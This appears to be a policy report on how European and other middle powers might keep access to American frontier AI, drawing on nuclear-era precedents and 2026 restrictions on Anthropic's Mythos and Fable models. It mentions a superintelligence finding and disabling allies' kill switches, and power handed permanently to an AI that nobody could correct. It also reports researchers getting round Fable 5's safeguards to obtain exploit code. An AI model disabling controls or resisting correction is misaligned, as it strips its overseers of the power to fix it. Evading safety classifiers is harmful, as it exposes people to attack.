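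Davidson also suggests that allies buy large stakes in AI companies, once these are listed on the stock market, in exchange for promises of access. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes more broadly that private ventures open to international investors develop AGI, while the government provides a legal framework and assurances. Foreigners would own part of the profits, but the American government could still tax those profits or forbid exports. A European pension fund might receive dividends from a model that European hospitals were no longer allowed to use. The proposal therefore assumes that the United States will respect foreigners' property even when it is very valuable.

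Davidson's proposed threat to supply China instead makes sense only if China would offer its own models in return, so he wants middle powers to keep good relations with China. Allies that rely on American troops would risk their defence by carrying out the threat, and China's models would have to be good enough to justify the change. A victorious China would also have the same incentive as the United States to break its promises. Even if allies would not want to carry out the threat, it can still be useful as long as Washington cannot be sure they are bluffing.

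All of these forms of leverage might fade as the American lead grew. Davidson's most drastic proposal, for a later stage, is meant to prevent this. The United States would let its allies install kill switches on American data centres, which the allies could use to destroy the centres if the United States cut off their access to the AI. The threat would grow with the value of the AI, instead of halving each year as in the earlier example.

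Washington would have to agree to this arrangement and then be unable to undo it. A superintelligence might find the switches and disable them, or developers might keep copies of the model elsewhere. Using a switch would also destroy the service the allies wanted, and might start a war. It is hard to imagine the Dutch prime minister blowing up a data centre in Virginia because the United States delayed an update for allies by three months. Nuclear threats, which are also part of Davidson's plan, have much the same problem. He wants nuclear-armed middle powers to keep the ability to strike back after an attack, for bargaining and not for use.

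Allies also have to coordinate for their leverage to be worth much. A reader of Davidson's post asked whether middle powers would stay together or form separate relationships with the United States. If they negotiated separately, Washington could offer good terms to the few countries whose products it could not replace and ignore the others. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) urge democracies to build AI infrastructure together and think these countries have only a short time to pull ahead.

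### A superintelligence that refuses

Davidson's second stage covers the case where middle powers lose their leverage. They would first ask for a pause or slowdown. The United States might refuse, since waiting has large downsides if the danger of losing control seems low. Even if it agreed, the pause would eventually end. So the middle powers would also demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

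In the optimistic case, Americans give up little in this bargain. They could still become as rich as they liked and protect themselves, and Davidson doubts that they care much about controlling other democracies. In return, other countries would cooperate economically and stop threatening American data centres. The second stage therefore depends on Americans wanting wealth and security much more than power over their allies, and still wanting this when they sign.

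Davidson himself objects that such a promise binds the United States only if nobody can undo it. A future president could order developers to retrain the AI, switch it off or train a stronger one without the restriction. Congress could pass a new law, or the army could destroy the data centres on which the AI runs. To rule all of this out, Americans would have to hand military and political power to the AI permanently. Davidson thinks this might seem insane to them. That reaction would be understandable, because nobody could correct the AI if it turned out to have a serious flaw.

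It would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors might be able to confirm how developers trained the AI, but allies would need to know whether humans, helped by other AIs, could ever overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

This standard is higher than necessary if the temptation is small. In the earlier example, breaking the promise was worth 1. If removing the refusal took a year of retraining and an ugly fight in Congress, together a loss of 2 for the United States, the promise would hold even after the ally had lost all its leverage. A refusal that Americans could reverse, but only slowly and in public, might protect allies fairly well from a government mildly tempted to bully them, but it would do little against one determined to dominate them.

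In practice, Davidson expects Americans to hand over control gradually to AI that refuses to crush other countries, with no clear moment when they can no longer take it back. Because the allies' leverage may be shrinking, he wants them to start early with smaller demands. They could ask to see the specifications of the models the American government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

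An AI that always refused to attack Europe would still leave a large gap in Europe's protection. The ultimatum over ASML in *Europe 2031* contains no threat of attack, only of a cutoff. Such an AI might help draft that ultimatum, since countries normally decide for themselves what to export. Davidson briefly suggests a stronger commitment, in which the superintelligence also ensures that middle powers keep equal access to frontier AI. That would deal with dependence, but Americans would have to give up control over their most valuable export as well as the option of conquest.

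### Sharing one project

Allies would have less need for promises if they owned part of the AI. Forethought's proposed multinational project is modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, and any four of its nine founding countries could block a major decision. It also includes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founding country would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

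The votes offer less protection than the safeguards. The United States would own 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would own 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and the last 23 percent would be for sale, including to companies, whose shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of that 23 percent, the United States would have about 68 percent of the voting shares, enough to reach the two-thirds majority for major decisions by itself. The only remaining check would be the separate requirement that six founders agree.

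The physical safeguards could fail too. Somebody has to decrypt a model to run it, so American soldiers who seized a working data centre might not need the other founders' permission to use it. The draft treaty is also only an interim arrangement. Members would have to settle the permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner, and by then the allies might have much less to bargain with.

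Forethought argues that by joining, the United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and be first in line for chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chips, close their markets or forbid their citizens to work on American AI. These threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would keep control of most decisions if it joined. The proposal assumes that Americans will accept partners when they have to give up little, but it does not rely on them to remain willing.

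*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together. It adds a chip agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without certified rules for frontier AI could not import advanced chips. That might make the world safer, but allies would become even more reliant on staying in the project.

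Another option is for allies to develop advanced AI without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that "bridge powers" do this together, and cites the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. The partners would not need American goodwill unless they needed American chips. But Davidson's doubt about catching up applies here, and a partnership that stayed a year behind might not protect its members from a superintelligence.

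### Keeping several projects

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether the West would do better with one project or several. A single project would not have to compete for customers, so people outside it would probably get worse AI and have less power. It would also work more closely with the American government, and no competing developer would have the expertise to expose abuses.

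A government could try to recreate competition inside a single project, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But a later government could drop that policy, whereas companies with rivals have to sell to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably be harmful because it would concentrate too much power.

The main arguments for merging concern China and security. Merging would end the race between Western companies and pool their compute, which could give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful. One project might also be easier to protect from theft. But a merger might prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the model. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear, and says a well-designed single project could be better than several badly regulated ones.

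A government could stop one company from getting too far ahead of the others by requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. If such rules covered foreign buyers, Europeans would always have fairly recent models to run on their own machines.

Several projects would protect Europeans from a greedy company, but not from a president who restricted every company's exports, as one does in *Europe 2031*. This solution assumes the American government will allow exports and let companies pursue their own profits. That may be the least demanding assumption of any of these proposals, because the government would only have to leave an existing market alone.

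### Stopping the race

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the team behind the Vassal's Wager, proposes that middle powers form a coalition and pressure the superpowers to stop, so that nobody builds superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

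The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its people. The advanced economies other than the United States produce about 36 percent of world output, according to Cerutti and colleagues, so they could easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because a fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, more than three times as many as live in the EU. A European coalition would need India or a large number of smaller developing countries.

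The coalition is supposed to grow as trade restrictions make it costly to stay outside. If one superpower joined, the other would face isolation from nearly everyone, and might join too. The proposal assumes the United States will race unless others make racing too expensive. This is also its weak point, because a government that expected superintelligence within a year or two might accept a terrible recession in exchange for permanent victory. The coalition would therefore have to form early, while many of its members still doubted that the danger was real. They would also be confronting the country that protects many of them.

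*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes that the United States and China lead the halt. This depends on both governments fearing superintelligence more than they want it. They might, since *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium can serve a superpower's interest. But the two superpowers would be the only initial members of the council governing the agreement. Other countries might join later if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development, so even under this agreement a European government would need something the superpowers wanted.

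## How the United States has treated allies when it held a decisive technology

The closest precedent for an allied bargain over superintelligence is Britain's bargain with the United States over the atomic bomb. Britain had something the Americans wanted and got a written promise in return, but within 18 months of the end of the Second World War it had lost most of what it had been promised. Europeans benefited more from American primacy in other cases, including the Marshall Plan, communications satellites and satellite navigation.

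### How Britain lost its lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need as little as 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Others had assumed it would take tons. A British committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might take only two years to build. The American programme was behind, partly because the official in charge had locked the British reports in a safe. In October Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took two months to reply, and the programmes stayed separate.

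By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British in atomic research. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that its pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should propose merging the two projects while it still had something to contribute. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, thought his country was doing "ninety percent of the work" and saw little reason to share. There was also a commercial motive. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told the British ambassador that officials who would return to big business after the war wanted to control the civilian uses of atomic energy, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

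Roosevelt restricted the exchange of atomic research with Britain in December 1942. Britain retaliated by withholding its scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. British officials worked out that building their own bomb would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and that it would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe. They decided to ask the Americans again.

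In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Aschenbrenner later took as his model for an AI alliance, the United States and Britain agreed not to use the bomb against each other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or give information about it to third parties. Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Britain agreed to share in any post-war commercial benefits on whatever terms the American president considered fair. The two countries would exchange scientific research freely, but they would share information about the design and operation of large plants only where this would speed up the project.

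Britain's nuclear partnership with the United States harmed another ally, France. In 1944 the Americans learned that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French reactor patents. They objected that this violated the Quebec Agreement, and Britain broke its promise.

### The cut-off

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on the atomic bomb project, for both military and commercial purposes, should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. Very few American officials knew about the agreement. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the Americans had no authenticated copy and had to ask the British for one, according to a note to Churchill in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Someone had apparently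 filed the American copy with naval papers because the project's code name, "Tube Alloys", sounded related to ships.

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help with reactors to make plutonium, and Truman refused. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal history by the State Department official Arneson, records Truman's explanation that the phrase covered only basic science. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, replied that it couldn't mean less than a full exchange of information, according to Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*. Britain had let the Americans build all the large plants during the war, so the Americans had gained the engineering knowledge.

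Congress settled the argument with the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. From January 1947, the act made it illegal to give foreigners, including allies, information about nuclear weapons. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written themselves a few days earlier.

The most charitable explanation is that the wartime agreements were kept secret from the senators who passed the law. Churchill showed the Quebec Agreement to Senator Brien McMahon, the law's sponsor, in January 1952. He told the House of Commons two years later that McMahon had replied that there would have been no such law if the senators had seen the agreement (Hansard, 1954). McMahon also said publicly that his committee had not known about the wartime agreements.

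But McMahon was probably too optimistic. When members of Congress did learn about the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, many were furious that Britain had a veto over the American bomb. In a poll in September 1949, 72 percent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England. Spies had made matters worse. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at a joint laboratory in Montreal, went to prison in 1946 for passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

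Congress was not solely to blame. Truman had already adopted his narrow reading of the agreements in April 1946, six weeks before the Senate passed the bill. Attlee nevertheless said in the same Commons debate that Truman's administration had been fully prepared to keep the agreements until the Senate prevented it. Roitto (2015), in a dissertation on British atomic policy, concludes that the Americans seem to have used the bomb to strengthen their position against Britain after the war.

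### What Britain could bargain with

Britain still had uranium. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, the two countries divided new ore equally. Britain had no plants ready to use its half, so its stockpile had reached 3,250 tons by November 1947. The American programme was running short, and the Americans badly wanted the British ore.

The Americans could also threaten to put conditions on aid to Britain. Senator Arthur Vandenberg chaired the committee that would consider the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for Europe. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense* records Vandenberg discussing the bomb that month with the State Department, which wanted to scrap the British veto and get the ore. Vandenberg said that if the department failed, he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to England.

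In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and agreed that the United States would get most of the ore. In return it got an exchange of information in nine areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly than the British had hoped. The president also lost his say over the commercial benefits, although Attlee later denied that Britain had traded one concession for the other.

Britain controlled something scarce that the United States increasingly needed, but gave most of it up because it needed American money. A European government that hoped to use chipmaking machines as leverage could face the same problem if its hospitals ran on American AI or its army relied on American troops.

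### How the exchange resumed

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one off the Australian coast in October 1952. *Sharing Atom Secrets*, a newspaper article from that month on Papers Past, called it almost certain that Congress would now change the law. Four weeks after the British test, the United States tested its first hydrogen device, and Britain was years behind again. In April 1954 Churchill told the Commons that there was still no agreement to exchange information on the design or production of weapons, according to Hansard.

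Some cooperation returned in 1955, when NATO members signed an agreement on atomic information to help them prepare for nuclear war. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and showed that it might soon be able to hit American cities with missiles. Three weeks later President Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to amend the McMahon Act. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test followed in November, and in July 1958 the two countries signed a defence agreement that restored the full exchange.

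Because Eisenhower's promise came before the successful test, the Soviet threat probably did more than British capability to change American minds. But Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which at the time meant Britain. By the time the cut-off ended, after more than 11 years, Britain had worked out how to make atomic and hydrogen bombs without American help.

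### Aid, satellites and navigation

While Congress kept atomic secrets from Europe, it also paid for European recovery. The Marshall Plan provided about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, or roughly 5 percent of what the United States produced in 1948. Nearly nine tenths of it was grants. In *Europe 2031*, the Americans offer Europeans payments that start at about €45 billion a year. That is less than 0.2 percent of current American output, while the Marshall Plan cost more than 1 percent a year.

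The United States had mixed motives for aiding Western Europe after the Second World War. In a letter of September 1947, reproduced in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Emergency Foreign Aid* (2014), Truman called the situation there critical, especially in France and Italy, which were running out of dollars. Both countries had large communist parties, and many Americans feared that hunger would help them win power. Europeans without dollars also couldn't buy American goods. In congressional testimony included in the Foundation's *Foreign Policy for a Post-War Recovery Program* (2014), a representative of American fruit growers complained of competition from Canadian apples and Argentine pears, and welcomed plans to send large quantities of American fruit to Europe.

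When Congress approved the Marshall Plan in 1948, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its main economic competitors were in ruins. The aid eased shortages in Western Europe and came with pressure to open trade, though it was probably too small to explain most of the region's rapid growth over the next generation. The plan is evidence against the prediction that a dominant America would let Europe decline.

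Intelsat, the organisation that Forethought used as a model for a multinational AI project, gave allies a stake in the technology. Eleven countries founded it in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Comsat, a company created by Congress, managed the network and began with 61 percent of the shares. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each country's share depended on how much it used the satellites. As other countries used them more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

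The United States had good reasons to share. An international phone call needs equipment at both ends, and European governments controlled their own telephone networks. Americans also wanted a Western system in place before the Soviet Union could offer a rival one. But the United States was less generous towards competitors. When France and Germany asked for an American rocket to launch their Symphonie communications satellites in the 1970s, it insisted that the two countries not use the satellites commercially. Partly for this reason, Europeans built their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

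GPS, the American military's satellite navigation system, was free for anyone to use, but until May 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. After President Clinton ended the practice, the error was usually 10 to 20 metres. The restriction had lost much of its value by then, because users could correct the errors with ground stations, and the military had found ways to block the signal in a particular region. American companies also wanted a more accurate product to sell.

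In 2002, after GPS had become accurate, EU governments approved the development of their own system, Galileo, because a foreign military could still switch the GPS signal off or degrade it again. American officials objected at first, partly because Galileo's signals might interfere with a new military GPS signal, but in 2004 the two sides agreed to make the systems compatible. Galileo began offering services in 2016 and cost more than €10 billion. Europe could wait 14 years for it because GPS kept working.

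### What decided each case

| Case | Rival | Could allies build their own? | American politics | Cost of sharing to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, 1946 | Soviet Union, still behind | Not yet | Congress feared spies | Possible loss of its monopoly |
| Bomb, 1958 | Soviet Union, catching up or ahead | Britain had done so | President and Congress agreed | Small |
| Marshall Plan, 1948 | Soviet Union and local communists | Does not apply | Exporters and anti-communists in favour | About 5 percent of a year's output |
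| Intelsat, 1964 | Soviet Union | Not for several years | Congress wanted a global network | Small |
| GPS, 2000 | None of importance | Yes, slowly | Companies wanted a better signal | Almost none |

A rival can make the leading country more or less willing to share technology with its allies. The Soviet Union was one reason the United States kept the bomb secret in 1946, before the Soviets had one, and also one reason it shared bomb designs with Britain in 1958, after the Soviets had built hydrogen bombs. If this pattern applies to AI, allies might get better access when China is close behind the United States than when it is far enough behind for secrecy to seem worthwhile.

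The Marshall Plan is the only one of these cases in which Americans gave up a lot, and they did so for a few years because a threat frightened them. In the other cases, they shared when they had to give up little. Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, but they fit Davidson's advice that allies should keep something the Americans need.

### Where the comparisons fail

The United States needed its allies throughout the Cold War. Its bombers flew from British airfields, and McMahon warned Truman in December 1951 that the bases could dominate the talks if Churchill bargained over everything at once. American manufacturers needed customers abroad, and the United States needed European soldiers in its alliance against the Soviet Union. Superintelligence that could run factories and design weapons might remove most of these needs. If it also gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage,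 the country would no longer have a rival to fear. American generosity after 1945 is therefore much better evidence about the years before superintelligence than about the years after it.

The bomb was also easier to catch up with than AI may be. Britain's first bomb in 1952 worked much like the American ones of 1945, and a country with enough hydrogen bombs to destroy its enemy gains little from better ones. British scientists who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos took their knowledge home. AI may keep improving, and if AI systems do the research, allies may have no returning scientists to learn from.

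The most important difference between the bomb and AI is that the bomb did not make anyone richer. Most of Western Europe never had one and prospered under American protection. Americans lost no sales by refusing to share it, but refusing to sell AI would cost American companies revenue and Europeans income. A refusal is therefore less likely with AI, but it would do more harm.

Civilian atomic energy shows how commerce can help allies. Churchill said in 1954 that he had always been sure the United States would not find it worthwhile to keep a commercial monopoly. By then Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful atomic technology with the world, but the United States kept weapon designs secret from Britain until 1958. Officials could release plans for a power station while keeping bomb designs secret. They may find this harder with AI, because a model that can repair a hospital's software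 can often find ways to break into it too.

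## What happened when American frontier AI was restricted, 2025 to 2026

American officials faced that problem in 2026, after Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Europeans waited months for it and lost access to a related model for 18 days. By December they could buy the strongest Anthropic model on general sale, but like Americans, they needed special approval to use its full hacking abilities. Anthropic and the US government made the main decisions, and no European government had a vote.

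### A limit on chips that never took effect

The first restriction was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country. The rule largely exempted 18 partners, including ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and the Baltic states, were in a middle tier with India and Brazil.

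The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and a few close allies. A country in the middle tier could import about 50,000 advanced chips over three years, unless it or its companies obtained special permission. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that many chips need about 70 megawatts. Poland, which was in the middle tier, could therefore have built an AI supercomputer nearly as large as Europe's biggest as of June 2026, but far smaller than the largest American one.

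The rule also required American cloud providers that used the rule's main exemption to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. It covered the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but foreigners could still have used those models over the internet. This made it milder than the fictional 2029 licensing rule in *Europe 2031*.

The European Commission replied that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Allies' objections apparently influenced the decision, although Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, had also lobbied against the rule.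 The rescission included no promise to Europe, so a later administration could bring the tiers back.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the factual part of their scenario, Juijn and colleagues report that the model had helped find thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, some of them decades old. Anthropic decided not to sell the model and set up Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used it to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. The company expected published models to catch up within six to twelve months.

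More than 40 organisations received Mythos, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leicht writes that the first list contained no company or government from outside the US. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test the model, but EU governments and European firms had no access.

Most Americans had no access either. CISA, the federal agency that helps banks and power plants defend themselves against hackers, still did not have Mythos on April 21, although some other agencies were using it. Glasswing therefore restricted nearly everybody and exempted a small group of partners that was at first entirely American.

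European officials were alarmed because Mythos had found flaws in systems that their banks, governments and infrastructure rely on, but no European institution could see the findings. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. It is hard to say how much the exclusion harmed them. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a bank in Frankfurt gets the repair too, but nobody in Glasswing had much reason to inspect software the bank wrote for itself.

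Anthropic then wanted to add about 70 organisations, many of them European, but the White House objected. Juijn and colleagues give two reasons. The first was security, which would have applied equally to an American hospital with poor defences. The second was that Anthropic had limited compute, and more partners would leave less for the US government. The second reason is closer to what the pessimists fear, because it implies that allies are competitors for a scarce supply.

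At the end of May, Anthropic nevertheless offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on June 1, but ENISA did not get access until September. According to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the two sides first had to agree on how to guarantee secure access at the European end, so Washington was not the only cause of the delay. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on September 10 that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a newer version. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that Glasswing had by then grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO.

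European pressure may have helped ENISA get access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for this, and a Commission spokesman told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the EU could use its new enforcement powers from August if necessary. Anthropic made its offer two months before those powers took effect and granted access about five weeks after they did. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether the pressure worked.

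Competition probably helped as well. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models while Anthropic was still withholding access, and ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it had access to Anthropic's Mythos (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). This supports Forethought's argument for keeping several American developers, at least when the government lets them choose their customers.

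### Thirty days for Washington

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asks developers to let the government examine their most powerful models for cyber risks before release. Federal agencies get up to 30 days with a model before anyone else, and the government helps choose which "trusted partners" may use it before the general public.

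The 30-day delay affects American businesses as much as European ones. But the choice of partners could favour Americans. Juijn and colleagues expect that officials choosing in secret would have little reason to include Europeans. The disadvantage of being left out depends on how quickly models go out of date. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and Fable 5.1 on September 1, 84 days apart. At that pace, partners who always got new models 30 days early would have a better model than everyone else for more than a third of the time.

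Leicht similarly notes that by late May a handful of American firms had been using Mythos, the best model, for two months, and no one had reported them using it for anything except strengthening their own defences. He worries that later models could speed up research or production, and that the effects of a permanent two-month lag in access might then accumulate. So far there is no evidence that early access has given firms that kind of advantage.

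Compliance with the order is voluntary, but a company might hesitate to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed it, his administration showed that it had a much stronger tool.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model on general sale. Anthropic launched it together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

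At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to deny both models to all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the Commerce Department had used its national-security export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

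The letter did not describe the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later identified the cause as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

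Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes giving the same problems to other models. Weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but if its account is right, the order kept Europeans from using an American model for something they could have done with a Chinese one.

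To end the suspension, Anthropic trained another classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and warn it quickly when safeguards failed. The department dropped its licence requirement after these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

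The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on June 26. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still discussing access for its remaining partners, some American and some foreign, with the government. Nationality mattered, since the first group included no foreign organisations.

The June 12 order made no exception for allies. British customers lost access to Fable 5 even though AISI had helped to test its safeguards before the launch. This may have had more to do with the law than with any policy towards Europe. Export controls are designed to apply to foreigners, and American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export. Officials who wanted a model off the market within hours may have used the power they had. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through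 a statutory process with clear and fair rules.

The administration had already clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the Defense Department called the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Leicht describes the export order as a means of settling another dispute, about cybersecurity. If so, Europeans were bystanders to a conflict between Americans, which is somewhat reassuring about American intentions, but they still lost access to the model.

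### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI, like Anthropic, came under pressure to limit its releases. According to DW, the government asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in stages. It gave a limited set of organisations access on September 3 and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. ENISA got access to Astra within about a week, compared with five months for Mythos. The shorter wait doesn't prove that Washington had become more relaxed, because a different company made each decision.

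Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Staged release had thus become normal for the most capable American models. A company can limit early use for reasons unrelated to Europe, such as reducing the risk of misuse or lacking the computing power to serve everyone at once. The effect on Europeans depends on who is in the first stage and how long it lasts.

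### What Europeans could use by December

Europeans had good access to American AI for ordinary work. In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In late November, its best model on general sale was Fable 5.2. Anthropic offered it to subscribers and through the large American cloud services for a fifth less than the previous version, and did not limit the offer to particular countries (*Claude Fable 5.2*).

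Mythos 5.2, the restricted version, is hardly better than Fable 5.2 at most of what businesses need. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos scored 75.3. The important difference is in hacking and biology, where Fable passes many requests to weaker models. Drug companies may notice this, in the United States as well as in Europe.

Governments had less complete access. According to Techzine, ENISA had Mythos 5 and Astra in September but not Mythos 5.1. Techzine cites an insider who said AISI did not have 5.1 either. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, so ENISA is two versions behind if it still has only Mythos 5. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of known software flaws, compared with 78.3 percent for 5.1.

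Security teams, including those outside the United States, can apply to Anthropic for these advanced abilities. They can also ask for Opus 5.5, which scored 81.3 percent on the same test with its safeguards off, better than Mythos 5.1. It is unclear how many European applicants succeed. But by the end of the year, an approved team might have got more from a fairly ordinary model than Glasswing's partners got from the best one in September.

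### Two agreements without Europe

In late September Trump made two agreements about advanced AI, and Europe took part in neither.

He reached the first with President Xi Jinping of China, who was visiting Washington. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence" and open a channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that their next exchange was due by November.

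The second was an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so neither American nor European courts could enforce it.

Neither agreement took anything away from Europeans. They could gain from both, since an accident at an American laboratory might harm them and a hotline between Washington and Beijing might prevent a war. The US-China dialogue may not have much effect soon. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, the economist Alicia García-Herrero argues that neither government intends to slow down and notes that Xi made no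 promise to do so.

Europeans worried more about what might come next. According to *No seat, no cards at the table* in The Business Times, their governments had long feared a confrontation between the United States and China, and now feared that the two would settle their differences at Europe's expense. The Commission did not comment on the summit. García-Herrero called Europe "non-existent" as a partner in AI talks. If the dialogue later led to rules on who could buy chips or use models, Europeans would hear of them only after the United States and China had agreed.

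### European reactions

In September, after the suspension of Fable 5, leading EU politicians still favoured building applications on foreign frontier models over developing their own. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, called that approach "an absolute trap" in November, because the United States or China might impose export controls on AI. His remarks appear in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CEO Mistral* (2026), a Greek report from a summit in Berlin.

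Mensch sells the alternative he recommends, and not every customer wants it. The German search engine Ecosia dropped Mistral's models because they did not meet its needs. Its chief executive said that switching to Chinese models had halved its costs and improved performance.

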